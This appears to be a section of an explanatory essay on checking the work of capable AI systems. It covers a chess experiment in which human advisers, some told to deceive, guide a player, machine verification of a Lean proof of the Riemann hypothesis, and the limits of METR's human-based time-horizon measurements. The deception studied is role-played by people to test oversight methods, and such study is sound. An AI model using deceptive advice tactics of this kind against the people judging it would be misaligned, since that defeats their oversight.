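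The advised player won, but afterward put a 70% probability on one of the deceivers being the honest adviser. That deceiver had given mostly good advice to build trust, and the computer's position collapsed before he could betray that trust. At one point, he made up a warning that a strong-looking queen move would get the queen trapped. An engine later showed that the warning was correct and had saved the player from a serious mistake.

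The player reported that judging suggested moves was much easier than thinking of good ones. In the second and last game, the advised player was new to chess and the advisers were rated about 1900. The player lost after hurriedly following a deceiver's advice over the honest adviser's objections. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they had to argue from general principles, which the deceivers could do just as well. Two games, with confusion over chess notation in one of them, are weak evidence, but they fit the debate results in suggesting that advice helps when the judge can follow the specific reasons for it.

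### Checking by machine

Sometimes a program can check a model's work, so no person has to judge it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

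Reading the proof at one line per second without a break would take more than six months, and mathematicians had failed to find a proof for over 160 years. Neither fact affected the check, which is equally simple for easy and brilliant proofs, and a persuasive style doesn't help a false proof pass.

People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in the Lean file is the one they wanted. If someone defined a term wrongly, Lean could correctly certify a proof of a different theorem. But the statement and its definitions are far shorter than the proof, and mathematicians can check them even if they could never have found the proof.

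The same approach works for other tasks in which a solution is hard to find but easy to test.

- Anyone can check the factors of a huge number by multiplying them.
- A program can check a claimed checkmate by trying every defense. Most of the players in the smothered-mate experiment missed the three-move mate, but any of them could have confirmed it once they saw it.
- A proof can establish that a computer program meets a precise written specification. Ordinary tests are weaker, because they cover only the cases someone thought to try.

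Chess as a whole falls in between. Game results measure strength without a stronger judge, but a short calculation usually can't settle the choice between two quiet moves in the middle of a game. A medical opinion, a summary or a research plan is harder still to check, because nobody can state in advance exactly what would make it correct.

### Measuring models that match skilled people

Whether work can be checked also affects how well anyone can measure what models can do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It also reports that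 models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

These measurements use human performance as their scale, which becomes less reliable toward the top. Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's earlier task set had few very long tasks, and that METR often had to estimate how long people would need for them. By early 2026, the best models were solving nearly everything in the set. Claude Opus 4.6, one of these models, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

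ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the time horizons to account for uncertainty in the human times, including tasks that no person had completed. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because it made the tasks look harder. The rate of growth changed by less than 10%. The trend is therefore much better established than any single model's time horizon.

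METR has to rely on people's judgment for work without a checkable answer. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful. Newer models were still improving at this kind of work. Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

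METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that models score substantially lower when people assess their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. At present, the most likely reason is that the work has real faults that the reviewers can see but the automatic tests miss. If models become better than the reviewers at this kind of work, a low score could also mean that the reviewers failed to recognize something good, as Crafty did with Kasparov's bishop move.
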